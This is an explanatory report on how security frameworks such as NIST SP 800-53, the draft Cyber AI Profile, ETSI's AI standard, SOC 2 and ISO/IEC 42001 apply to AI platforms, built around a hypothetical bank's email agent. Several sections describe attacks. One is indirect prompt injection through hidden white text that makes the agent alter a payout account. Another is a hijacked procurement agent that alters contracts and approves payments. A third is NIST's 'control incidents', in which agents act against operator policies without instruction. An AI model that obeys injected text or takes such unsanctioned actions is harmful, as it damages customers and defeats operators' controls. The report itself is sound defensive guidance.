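# Security risk management frameworks for AI platforms: policy, attestation, logging and revocation

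## AI platforms, their security risks and the controls that frameworks ask for

An AI platform consists of the models, serving software, data stores, tools and accounts through which an organisation offers or uses artificial intelligence. A security risk management framework is a set of security outcomes or controls, with a process for choosing and applying them and checking that they work. A control is a specific safeguard, such as disabling an account within a day of its owner leaving the company. The best-known frameworks were developed for ordinary computer systems, and much of the current debate is about how far they apply to AI platforms.

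### The parts of a platform and the parties behind it

A hypothetical regional bank with 200,000 account holders has given an agent access to its inbox. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts as well as producing text. This one reads about 960 emails over an eight-hour day, works out what each sender wants and writes the result to the customer database, such as a new address, a cancelled card or a note for the mortgage desk. The bank rents the underlying model through a cloud vendor and did not build it.

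The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, sit on the vendor's machines, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Serving software loads the weights, passes text to the model and returns the text it generates. The stored text includes the bank's standing instructions to the agent (the system prompt), the emails, the replies and whatever the agent keeps as memory between tasks. Tools connect the model to the mail server and the database. The bank's staff and the vendor's engineers have their own accounts, and the agent logs in with machine accounts.

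Official lists of the parts differ a little. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists models, agents, algorithms, prompts and data. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds external tools, memory and planning workflows, and treats each component as one more place to attack. A US executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) therefore uses the term "SI agent", defined as a model plus the software that equips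 it with tools, for the same kind of thing as the bank's mail agent.

Several organisations share this agent. The developer trained the model and licenses it to the cloud vendor, which hosts it. The bank is the vendor's customer and the operator, meaning that it runs the agent day to day. The vendor pays a subcontractor for technical support, and the subcontractor's staff can open stored conversations when they investigate a fault.

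ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body, sorts such parties into developers, system operators, data custodians (who control the permissions and integrity of data), end-users and affected entities. One organisation can hold several of these roles. In an example from AI News, a financial firm that fine-tunes an open-source model for fraud detection is both developer and system operator. Several organisations can also share a role, because ETSI defines system operators to include organisations that deploy a model in their own infrastructure and businesses that deploy one for others under contract. The bank and its cloud vendor may therefore both be system operators of the same agent, and a duty addressed to "System Operators", such as keeping logs, does not specify which of them must carry it out.

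### Risk as likelihood and harm

Security teams usually judge a risk by how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. They sort the harm under three properties. The bank loses confidentiality if an outsider reads the emails, integrity if someone falsifies the database, and availability if the agent or the database stops working. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* are meant to protect the same three properties (an overlay adapts a general control catalogue to one kind of system).

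A hypothetical example shows how the two factors interact. Suppose the bank estimates a 5% chance each year that an attacker hijacks the agent, and each falsified record costs $10 to repair. If the agent can write to all 200,000 records, a successful attack could cost $2 million, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A mail filter that halves the chance of an attack reduces this to $50,000. Alternatively, the bank can limit the agent to the record of whoever sent the email it is handling. An attacker who gets a thousand malicious emails through can then damage at most a thousand records, which would cost $10,000 to repair, so the expected loss is $500 a year.

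The 5% is uncertain because attackers adapt and the bank lacks a long record of past incidents, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact figure. If it were 10%, both remaining losses would double, and the limit on access would still leave one hundredth of the loss that the filter leaves.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by reversibility as well as by likelihood and impact. This seems right for a bank, because staff can change an address back but cannot always recall a payment. These assessments normally go into a risk register, which lists risks and their owners. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, Witte (2026) proposes that technology teams' registers feed into the risk profile of the whole enterprise, so that the bank's directors would consider the mail agent's risks alongside those of bad loans.

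### What AI adds to ordinary software

Most of that arithmetic would apply to any program with access to a database. A language model differs first in how it takes in text. A conventional program keeps its instructions apart from its data, but a model receives both in one stream, so it can mistake words in an email for an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and describe it as "indirect" when the order arrives in material that the agent fetched or received. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-reading agent to download malware.

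At the bank, an outsider might send a routine request to update a phone number and add, in white text on a white background, an instruction to change the payout account on somebody else's record. The agent passes the whole message to the model, which treats the hidden instruction as part of the task, and the agent calls the database tool with its own valid credentials. The database accepts the change because the agent's account is authorised to make it. The attacker has not stolen a password or exploited a flaw in the database software. Limiting the agent to the sender's own record would block this version of the attack, but not one from somebody who can forge an account holder's address. Filters that look for malicious instructions also help, but the six agencies describe such input controls as a partial mitigation.

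The attack is valuable to an attacker because the agent holds credentials. Agents authenticate with secret keys or tokens, which attackers can steal when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or stores them badly. Attackers may not need to steal them, however. In one scenario from the same guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and, through the agent, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted account performed every action. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy.

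Engineers have not yet settled how best to give agents their own identities. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) only proposes a project to demonstrate how it could be done. An agent with credentials can also do damage when no attacker is present. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for significant actions that an agent takes without instruction from the operator or an adversary and that compromise the operator's policies or security measures.

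Model weights are files, so a thief can copy them and run the model elsewhere, without the vendor's filters, accounts or logs. Revoking access later does not affect the copy. The developer bears most of the loss, but the bank would share it if it had fine-tuned the model on its own correspondence, because attackers can sometimes infer training data from a model's outputs. ETSI requires "proportionate protections" wherever weights could be confidential, which leaves a lot to the developer's judgement.

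A vendor may also change a model after the customer has tested it. The bank may test its agent on one version in March and find in June that the vendor serves another. ETSI recommends ("should") that developers test a major update as if it were a new model and help operators evaluate changes, for instance with preview access. But it requires ("shall") operators to re-run evaluations on the released models they intend to use and to tell end-users before a model changes. If the vendor changes the model without notice, the bank cannot meet either requirement in time.

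Even a test on the right version proves less than it would for ordinary software. Megas and colleagues describe AI behaviour as more dependent on context, more opaque and harder to predict than that of other computer systems, and ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical. The catalogue of attacks is also unfinished. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification centred on attacks against agents, with comments open until 18 December.

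### Framework, standard, law and contract

People often use these four words loosely, but the differences between them determine who can complain when a safeguard is missing. A framework is usually voluntary. Megas and colleagues describe NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the basis of their draft, as voluntary guidance, and a company may adopt all or part of it.

A standard is a fixed text that a recognised body has approved by a set procedure, often worded so that an assessor can check an organisation against it. ETSI's document is a standard in this sense. National standards bodies approved it, as Digital Watch reported in *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. The deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards was 30 September 2026. Organisations have to follow a standard only if a law or a contract requires it.

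Law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed. The EU's AI Act, for example, places duties on "providers" and "deployers" of AI systems, and ETSI notes that an operator can become a provider by changing the system. A contract generally binds only the parties to it. The bank therefore has little contractual power over its cloud vendor's support subcontractor, unless its agreement with the vendor contains a flow-down, a term that the vendor must also impose on its own subcontractors.

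The same safeguard, such as logging what users do, can appear as advice in a framework, a "shall" in a standard, a duty in a statute and a clause in the bank's contract. Only the statute and the contract give somebody a legal remedy if the logs do not exist.

### Five instruments across the lifecycle

A policy is a rule about who or what may do which things on the platform. It can be written in a document, checked by software at every request, or both. An example is "The agent may change a postal address but never a payout account." The document alone does not prevent the agent from changing a payout account.

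NIST's glossary entry for *attestation* records two meanings that are easy to mix up. Organisational attestation is a statement by a company or its auditor that stated controls are in place. Remote attestation is a cryptographic statement, signed by hardware, of what software a machine is running. The bank might learn from an auditor's report that the vendor restricts access to stored emails, and from a signed measurement which build of the serving software handled them this morning. Neither kind is a promise, and the international definition of organisational attestation, reproduced on Gaia-X's *Attestation* page, includes a note that such an assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

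An audit log records who or what took each action, when, and on what, so that others can check it later. NIST defines it more briefly as a "chronological record of system activities". To be useful, an agent's log also needs the model version, the tools the agent called and the material it had read. Otherwise, an investigator could find a falsified account number, for example, but not the email that caused it.

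Revocation means withdrawing access from a person, program, agent or vendor. The revocation delay runs from the decision until the access has stopped working everywhere. Suppose the bank's security officer decides at 10:00 to revoke the agent's access, an administrator disables its account at 10:05, and the database keeps accepting a stored permission until 10:45. The delay is 45 minutes, long enough for the agent to handle another 90 emails at two a minute.

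Contractual control uses enforceable promises to govern what a vendor or operator does. These promises can cover notice before a model changes, limits on subcontractors, access to logs, or zero data retention, under which the vendor processes prompts and responses but does not store them.

ETSI divides a system's life into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. For a buyer like the bank, design and development amount to deciding whether to acquire or build the system, and maintenance is easier to follow when split into operating the system and changing it.

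| | Acquire or build | Deploy | Operate | Change | Retire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | Decide which tasks and data the agent may touch | Grant only the access those tasks need | Check each request against the rules | Review permissions when a model or tool changes | Decide what to delete and what to keep |
| **Attestation** | Obtain the vendor's audit report | Verify what software the machines run | Renew both kinds as they age | Verify the new version | Obtain a statement that the vendor deleted the data |
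| **Audit log** | Record where models and data came from | Switch logging on before the first real email | Record prompts, tool calls and changes of permission | Record model versions and edits to the system prompt | Keep the logs as long as investigators may need them |
| **Revocation** | Check that every grant of access can end | Give the agent its own credentials, so that they can end separately | Withdraw access after a departure or a compromise | Remove permissions that the new version does not need | Cancel every remaining account and key |
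| **Contractual control** | Agree audit rights, flow-downs and exit terms | Settle who configures and who monitors | Enforce notice of incidents | Enforce notice and a test period | Enforce the return or deletion of data |

The bank can fill in most of the policy row by itself, but for attestation and nearly everything under "change" it depends on what the vendor will show or sign. ETSI's standard covers retirement in the least detail. Its two end-of-life provisions cover data, models and configuration details but don't explicitly mention credentials, even though a forgotten machine account can easily remain after the agent that used it is gone.

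### Five views and four disputes

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about which instrument to rely on most. Some want organisations to extend their existing security controls to AI, adapting them where necessary. Others rely on outside auditors to examine how a vendor runs its platform and certify the result. Supporters of cryptographic proof want the platform to prove what software it is running, so that the bank need not take the vendor's word for it. Others would set a system's security to match the strongest attacker likely to target it. Still others want the law to fix security duties, so that they no longer depend on what a vendor volunteers or a customer can negotiate.

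Four practical questions apply to all of these views. The first is who should hold the logs, since the bank and the vendor both have reasons to want them and each copy is another target for theft. The second is whether revocation works when tested, or whether access continues after the console shows the account as disabled. The third is whether a contract can control a vendor or an operator whose systems the other side cannot inspect. The fourth is whether following a framework makes a platform safer or mostly improves its documentation.

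## The view that existing security controls should be extended to AI

The bank's mail agent logs in with an account, changes records in a database and leaves entries in a log. The bank had rules and staff for accounts, databases and logs before it bought any AI. NIST and those who follow it conclude that the bank should bring the agent under its existing security programme and add to that programme only where AI requires something new. Megas and colleagues wrote their draft profile for organisations that already run such a programme, and they do not intend it to replace existing frameworks.

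### The case for a single programme

In the white-text attack on the bank, only the model's mistake is specific to AI. The mail server that delivers the hidden instruction and the database that accepts the change are ordinary systems. An AI security team with its own inventory, logs and incident plan would see only the model's part in the attack, unless it duplicated what the bank's security staff already have.

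A separate AI regime also leaves gaps between it and the existing controls. Under AC-2, the account management control in NIST's general catalogue, the bank ties its account processes to its personnel processes, so the departure of the employee who owns the agent should prompt somebody to look at the agent's account. If a separate AI office keeps the list of agents, somebody has to remember to tell that office about the departure.

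NIST deliberately kept the catalogue largely free of references to particular technologies, so that organisations would start from what they need to protect and then work out how each control applies. As a result, it suits agents better than its 2020 date would suggest. It already requires organisations to control the access of "subjects", which include processes acting on behalf of a user. AC-2(8) covers accounts that software creates and deactivates while it runs, as a system of several agents might do. AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive command. If the bank applied that to payout accounts, a hijacked agent could not change one by itself, however the attacker had hijacked it.

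Megas and colleagues reviewed all 106 outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to identify what AI changes. For many outcomes, their only advice on securing AI systems is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". For example, they give protecting stored data their highest priority because poisoned or leaked data can ruin a model, but the remedies they name are encryption and backups.

### From a policy sentence to an accepted risk

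Organisations that follow NIST put policy into practice through the NIST Risk Management Framework, which is intended for any type of technology and for organisations of any size or sector (NIST, 2016). Its seven steps are prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor.

The first preparation task that NIST (2024) lists is to name whoever will carry out the framework, who may come from outside the organisation. The bank gives the job to its head of information security, who needs a policy to work from. Under the control AC-1, an organisation writes down the purpose and scope of its access policy and who is responsible for what. It names an official to manage the policy, and decides how often to review it and which events, such as a breach or a new law, should prompt an earlier review. It also writes separate procedures for staff to follow when carrying out the policy.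 NIST warns that simply restating controls "does not constitute an organizational policy or procedure."

The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025) is one such document. The department built it from the catalogue's controls, and it names the acting security chief as its approver. The bank's policy can be much shorter. Its rule for the agent might read: "The mail agent may change a postal address but never a payout account, and it loses all access within 15 minutes of a decision to withdraw it."

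The bank categorises the system by estimating how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. It rates the harm from falsified records as moderate, the middle of three levels. The bank then gives the whole system the highest of the three properties' ratings, which here is also moderate.

The bank then selects controls from the catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. The catalogue has 20 families, each with a short code, such as AC for access control, AU for audit and SA for buying systems and services. Many controls contain blanks, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters. NIST also publishes a ready-made selection, or baseline, for each impact level. The moderate baseline includes AC-2 but leaves out AC-3(8), the control on revoking authorisations, so the bank has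 to add that one itself.

| What the policy requires | Control | What the bank writes in the blank | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own account and a named owner | AC-2, account management | Review accounts every 30 days; tell the account manager within an hour when an account is no longer needed | Compare the accounts on the database with the approved list |
| Access ends within 15 minutes of a decision | AC-3(8), revocation of access authorisations | 15 minutes, on every connected system | Revoke a test agent's access and time its last successful write |
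| Staff can trace any change to its cause | AU-2, event logging | Log every email read, tool call, model version and change of permission | Pick ten changed records and find the email behind each |
| Nobody can quietly rewrite the log | AU-9, protection of audit information | Alert the security desk to any unauthorised access, change or deletion | Try to delete an entry from the agent administrator's account |
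| The vendor follows comparable rules | SA-9, external system services | A monthly report of which support staff opened stored emails | Compare the report with the bank's own support tickets |

The bank implements the controls and documents how it did so. NIST then calls for an assessment of whether each control is in place, operates as intended and produces the desired result. The bank's revocation control could meet the first two criteria and fail the third. The procedure exists and the administrator follows it promptly, but the database's stored permission extends the delay to 45 minutes. In its notes on AC-3(8), NIST explains that access may continue until the program next tries to open the file or record, and that an organisation that needs immediate revocation must find another way to get it if the system can't provide it.

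The bank cuts the life of stored permissions to ten minutes. Revocation now takes at most 15 minutes, five for the administrator to act and ten for the permission to expire, which just meets the policy. At two emails a minute, the agent could still handle 30 emails after a decision to revoke, down from 90.

Someone senior must then accept the remaining risk. In an older, six-step description of the framework, NIST defines authorisation as a decision that the risk to the organisation, individuals and others is acceptable. The bank's chief operating officer accepts those 30 emails and the expected loss of $500 a year that remained after the bank limited the agent to the sender's own record. The officer could instead refuse, or allow the agent to read emails but not write to the database. In the last step, monitoring, the bank repeats the tests and revisits the decision when something changes,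 such as the vendor's model.

### What the draft Cyber AI Profile adds

The Cybersecurity Framework works at a higher level than SP 800-53. It lists outcomes that an organisation should reach, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 assigns each outcome a proposed priority in three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues set the priorities from 1 (high) to 3 ("foundational", which they stress is different from low), and call the exercise subjective, based on observation and expert judgement.

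| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart | Main advice under "Secure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish a security policy (GV.PO-01) | 3 | 1 | 3 | Standard practice |
| Review and update the policy (GV.PO-02) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Update more often |
| Put security terms in supplier contracts (GV.SC-05) | 2 | 2 | 3 | Standard method, but cover data as well as software and hardware |
| Track a supplier's risks throughout the relationship (GV.SC-07) | 1 | 1 | 3 | Standard practice |
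| Manage identities and credentials (PR.AA-01) | 1 | 2 | 1 | Give AI systems their own, so that staff can trace their actions |
| Define and enforce permissions (PR.AA-05) | 1 | 2 | 1 | Consider new policies for AI systems |
| Generate logs for monitoring (PR.PS-04) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Record AI-specific settings, such as detection thresholds |

In the two policy rows, Megas and colleagues say that an organisation can write a security policy for its AI systems much as it would for anything else, but must revise it more often because threats and capabilities change quickly. They also want customers to check, before signing with a supplier, that its training methods and data are "accessible and transparent". A regional bank that rents a leading commercial model will probably not get that transparency, whatever priority it assigns to the check.

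Logging is the only one of these outcomes with top priority in all three areas. Under "Defend", the draft suggests that logs show the request, the response and whether the response matched policy, which would also suit the mail agent. It also suggests that organisations "consider" protecting logs from tampering. But the SP 800-53 controls listed beside this outcome, which include AU-2 and five others from the audit family, omit AU-9, the control for protecting audit information. The draft lists AU-9 beside the protection of data in use. A bank that worked from the logging row alone could end up with detailed logs that an intruder can edit.

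The draft is still preliminary. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. The status on NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, is still "Reviewing Comments".

### The planned overlays

An overlay works at the level of individual controls. NIST plans SP 800-53 overlays for five use cases: generative assistants such as chatbots, predictive models, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers.

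In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) explains how it intends to build control overlays for AI. Its staff match known attacks on AI to controls in the catalogue, identify the controls that an organisation with the moderate baseline should already have, and tailor controls to the use case. Tailoring can mean recommending a parameter value, changing the control's wording, or adding explanation. The outline shows 11 examples for predictive AI. NIST adds explanation to all 11, recommends a parameter value for one, and changes the wording of none. For least privilege, which is already in the moderate baseline, NIST adds that organisations should work out the minimum access for models and data pipelines as well as for users.

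These are only samples, and NIST has asked whether the catalogue needs entirely new controls, but they fit the view that the existing requirements mostly hold. At least one control seems to need new wording, though. AC-2(13) requires an organisation to disable the accounts of "high-risk individuals" within a set time. NIST's definition includes people through whom adversaries will cause harm. Adversaries can cause harm through a hijacked agent in the same way, but the control refers only to individuals.

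NIST planned to publish drafts of the introductory volume and the predictive overlay by 30 June, the end of the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. When it updated the project page on 20 October, the latest overlay text there was still the January outline. The update mainly changed the name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, following the September executive order. Documents that NIST had already issued kept their old wording. The volume on agents, which the bank needs, is planned last.

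### The British code and the European standard

By contrast, when ETSI (2026) announced its standard in January, it described AI as "a distinct cybersecurity challenge" that needs defences suited to its new characteristics. The examples in ETSI's text include data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious material in a model's training data, and indirect prompt injection.

*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the UK technology trade association techUK, traces the standard to the UK government's voluntary code of practice and to earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies. Some of the standard's 13 principles, such as documenting prompts and enabling human responsibility for AI systems, would be unusual in an ordinary security standard. Others, such as securing the infrastructure and keeping up with patches, have been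 common security advice for the past 20 years. ETSI classes AI security as a subset of cybersecurity and opens each principle with references to related standards.

ETSI and NIST disagree less than the announcement suggests, and mostly about where an organisation should begin. A company can use ETSI's requirements as a self-contained list, and a companion specification covers how to evaluate a system against them. NIST's drafts are most useful to a company that already has ordinary security controls in place. The bank could reasonably use both, offering its AC-2 and AU-2 records as evidence that it meets ETSI's provisions on access and monitoring.

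### Are the drafts too late and too loose?

Critics say that official texts lag behind the technology. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) make this case in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, using MCP, a widely adopted open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The specification did not support authentication until March 2025. They cite a security firm's count of more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with authentication switched off. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark secretly copied every outgoing message to attackers. Employees can connect AI applications to MCP servers without an engineer, and nobody can list in advance which tools an agent will call. If someone at the bank had connected the mail agent to the unofficial Postmark server, the monthly review of accounts might have found nothing wrong.

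Errico and colleagues argue that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (a broader guide to trustworthy AI) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 concentrate on problems such as bias, and lack specific controls for authenticating agents or monitoring their tool calls. They work at companies that sell security products, so they have some commercial interest in reporting this gap. Their comparison also omits SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of detailed controls. Their own remedies, including per-user authentication, sandboxes and a central gateway for tool traffic, extend familiar practice. They map these remedies to the frameworks they criticise so that companies can fit them into existing compliance programmes.

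The remaining complaint, about time, is fair. NIST published its concept paper for the overlays in August 2025, and the agent volume may not be final until 2027. Defenders of extending existing controls can reply that the bank doesn't have to wait, since every control in its table is already published. They can add that a text which followed each new protocol would soon be out of date. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists both the profile's stability over time and ideas for more specific guidance among the main themes of a January meeting, and it is hard to provide both. The defenders' reply works for a bank whose security department can translate existing controls to AI, but it is much weaker for a ten-person firm that rents an agent and has no security programme to extend.

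The other complaint is that the outcomes are too loose to test. The draft profile advises organisations to establish "guardrails and backup plans", and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether the bank has done so. NIST's answer is that the profile sets the direction, and the controls become testable when somebody fills in their blanks. "Within 15 minutes" is testable, but the bank chose that limit itself. Had it written "24 hours", its original 45-minute delay would have passed, and so would a delay long enough for the agent to process a full day's 960 emails. A pass shows that the bank follows its own policy, which may be lax. Recommended values in the overlays would help, but so far NIST has proposed them for one control in 11.

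### Turning the assessment into rules

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) address disagreement between assessors, objecting that many assessments rest on narrative checklists and personal judgement, so nobody can reproduce the result from the same evidence. In their method, an assessor inspects specified engineering records, such as configuration files, build logs and vulnerability scans, and scores each control from 0 to 3 against a written rubric. Software then applies fixed rules, which the researchers derived from a date-stamped copy of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. For each attack technique, the software gives a feasibility level from 0 to 3, a separate impact level and a trail back to the evidence.

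Several properties of these rules have been proved for every possible combination of scores. The most useful is monotonicity, which means that strengthening a control can never raise an attack's calculated feasibility.

They then tried the method on five open-source AI projects. In one experiment, they raised the same group of controls to the top score in every project and ran the rules again. A combined index of feasibility and impact fell by about 7% for KServe, a system for serving models (from 198 to 184), and by about 18% for a project called Cassava Example (from 324 to 266). In KServe, the number of techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from two to nine. The worst-case technique did not improve, because it depended on controls outside the group, so a board that sees only an average score could miss it.

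This experiment changed scores on paper, so it tested how the rules respond but did not show that attacks became harder. The researchers also made real changes to copies of projects, adding software inventories and automated security scans, to check that the results would change. They state that feasibility is not a probability and that the method does not predict incidents.

The method also still depends on human judgement, because a person assigns each 0 or 3 and people decided which controls count towards which defence. It does remove disagreement about what follows from the scores, and two assessors who differ can find the score on which they disagree. The bank could already apply the method to its own half of the mail agent. For the rented model, it would need the vendor's build logs and deployment settings, which the vendor is unlikely to give to every customer who asks.

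## The view that outside auditors should certify how a platform is run

Standards bodies, auditors and many corporate buyers would rather have one qualified outsider inspect a cloud vendor and report to all its customers than have each customer inspect it. The vendor has good reasons to refuse when a bank asks for its build logs. If 3,000 business customers each sent two people for a week every year, the vendor would host 6,000 person-weeks of inspection annually, and it would be letting all those outsiders get close to other customers' data. Many of them would not know what to look for.

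Outside certification suits the bank, which is too small to demand a visit and employs nobody who has audited a model-hosting service. An auditor who has seen fifty such services can tell a weak procedure from an unusual one, and an accounting firm can lose its licence for signing something false. The weakness is that the vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor, while the customers who rely on the result see only what the auditor wrote.

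### A vendor's own word

The lowest level of organisational attestation is a statement that the vendor writes and signs about itself, without any outside testing. This still has some value because a named executive is on record, and customers or prosecutors can pursue the company if the statement is false.

Until January 2026 the US government relied on such statements for much of the software it bought. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, told agencies to collect a self-attestation before using certain third-party software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency provided the form (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). The signer vouched, among other things, that the company secured the systems it built software on, tracked where its code came from and used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities.

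OMB's director ended the general requirement on 23 January with *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), which rescinded the 2022 memorandum, M-22-18, and a companion to it. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but each now writes an assurance policy to match its own risks. An agency may still use the form, and may also write into a contract the right to a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components). For a cloud platform, this list should cover the live production environment.

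Vought's main complaint is that the old process "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". This has some merit, because a careful company and a careless one can sign the same form, and an official who has the form on file has little reason to ask anything else. Vought also objects that the policy ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from setting their own requirements. But he calls the old process "unproven" without offering evidence that agencies will do better by themselves.

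The case for the single attestation form is much the same as the case for a single audit. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* says the government wanted one standard approach after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), expects the new "ad hoc approach" to leave sellers less certain of what agencies want. But the law firm Wiley's alert, *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), notes that the old attestation had also created uncertainty. Without the single form, a company that sells to twenty agencies may soon face more paperwork, but that is little evidence that the form made its software more secure.

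### What auditors and certifiers examine

An American vendor will most likely give the bank a SOC 2 report, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor's management describes the system and asserts that its controls meet the criteria. A licensed accounting firm then tests the assertion and gives an opinion, which may be clean, qualified or adverse. Every report must cover security, but the vendor decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A bank concerned about who can read its emails should check that the report covers confidentiality.

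A Type I report assesses the design of a vendor's controls on one date. For example, the auditor might read the procedure for closing the accounts of people who leave and find that it is sensible and in place on 31 March. A Type II report assesses how the controls operated over a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor might obtain a list of everyone who left between April and September, pick some names and check when staff closed each account. Only the Type II audit could reveal that everybody ignored the procedure in July.

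For certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security management, an accredited certification body examines whether the company has a working process for finding and treating its security risks. The company goes through the standard's 93 reference controls, decides which apply to it and justifies any omissions in writing. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body makes a shorter visit each year.

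ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, takes the same approach to managing AI. Its 38 reference controls include assessing how a system might affect people and recording where its data came from. The certificate covers the organisation, not a model. In principle, a company could hold one even if its mail agent followed every instruction hidden in white text in an email, as long as the company had assessed that risk, decided what to do about it and followed its own process. Errico and colleagues raised a similar objection about missing controls for agents' logins and tool calls.

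The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tried to fill that gap in 2025 with its AI Controls Matrix, a list of 243 control objectives in 18 areas. The matrix indicates which party should own each objective, such as the cloud provider, the model provider or the customer. That would settle some of the questions about who is responsible for what that ETSI leaves open by having the bank and its vendor share the role of "system operator". The alliance also runs STAR, a public register of vendors' assessments. At the first level of STAR's AI programme, a vendor publishes its own answers to a questionnaire based on the matrix. At the second, it adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

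| | Who signs | What the signer examines | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-attestation** | An executive of the vendor | Whatever the vendor chose to check | Any outside test |
| **SOC 2 Type I** | A licensed accounting firm | Design of the controls on one date | Whether staff follow them afterwards |
| **SOC 2 Type II** | A licensed accounting firm | Design, and samples of operation over a period | Excluded suppliers; anything after the period |
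| **ISO/IEC 27001** | An accredited certification body | The process for managing security risk | Sites and products outside the stated scope |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | A certification body | The process for managing AI | How a given model behaves under attack |
| **STAR for AI, level 1** | The vendor | Its own answers on the AI Controls Matrix | Any outside test of the controls |
| **STAR for AI, level 2** | The vendor and a certification body | The vendor's answers, plus its process for managing AI | An outside test of every answer |

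Scope causes more trouble than the choice of rung. In a SOC 2 report, a vendor can name a supplier but leave out that supplier's controls, which auditors call the carve-out method. If the bank's vendor did this with its support subcontractor, the opinion might be clean without covering the people most likely to read the bank's emails. The bank would need the subcontractor's own report.

SOC 2 reports also list controls that the customer must operate for the vendor's controls to work. If the vendor closes a bank employee's account only when the bank sends notice, and the bank forgets, the account stays open despite the vendor's clean opinion. A report covering April to September may also not reach the bank until the following March. Vendors often cover the months between with a signed "bridge letter", which is again self-attestation. Remote attestation is used to check what software is running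 today.

### What a clean sample can show

Auditors rarely check everything, so they can miss failures. Suppose the vendor closed 2,000 accounts during the period and got 5% of them wrong, so that 100 former users could still log in. If the auditor draws 25 of the 2,000 at random, a common sample size for a frequent control, the chance of finding no failures is about 28% (0.95^25).

The auditor can also use this calculation to choose a sample size. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the auditor needs a sample large enough that, if the rate were 5%, the chance of finding no failures would be at most 5%. The smallest such sample is 59 items, because with 58 the chance is still 5.1%. If the auditor plans to tolerate one failure, the sample has to grow to 93. Twenty-five items with no failures support only the claim, at the same confidence level, that the rate is below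 about 11%.

Auditors can fairly answer that a sample is only part of their evidence. They also interview staff, read system settings and watch people work, and they promise reasonable assurance, not certainty. If software closes leavers' accounts automatically, one careful test of the software may be better evidence than a sample of 59 tickets. Often it is best to check every leaver instead of a sample. A computer can match a list of 2,000 leavers against a list of live accounts in a few seconds, and a buyer could reasonably insist on this check.

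The value of even a full match depends on what the auditor counts as success. An auditor who looked only at the bank's ticket for the mail agent would have recorded when the administrator disabled its account, but missed the 40 minutes during which the database still accepted the agent's changes. An average failure rate can also be the wrong measure, because an attacker needs only one open account. If the vendor gets 0.5% of closures wrong, ten accounts stay open, and a sample of 59 will miss all ten about 74% of the time. A sample also can't include credentials that are missing from the list.

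### Delve and LiteLLM

The arithmetic assumes that somebody drew a sample, but in March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that this had not happened for many young companies. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the compliance startup Delve of producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for audit firms that then "rubber stamp" the reports. The post also alleged that Delve skipped major requirements while telling clients they had met all of them.

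According to the consultancy blog Development Corporate, the investigation found identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors, in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports. Shared wording is weak evidence by itself, since accounting firms reuse standard language and every SOC 2 report has the same structure. The shared errors are more of a concern because they suggest that nobody read the text closely, but they don't suggest that the tests were skipped.

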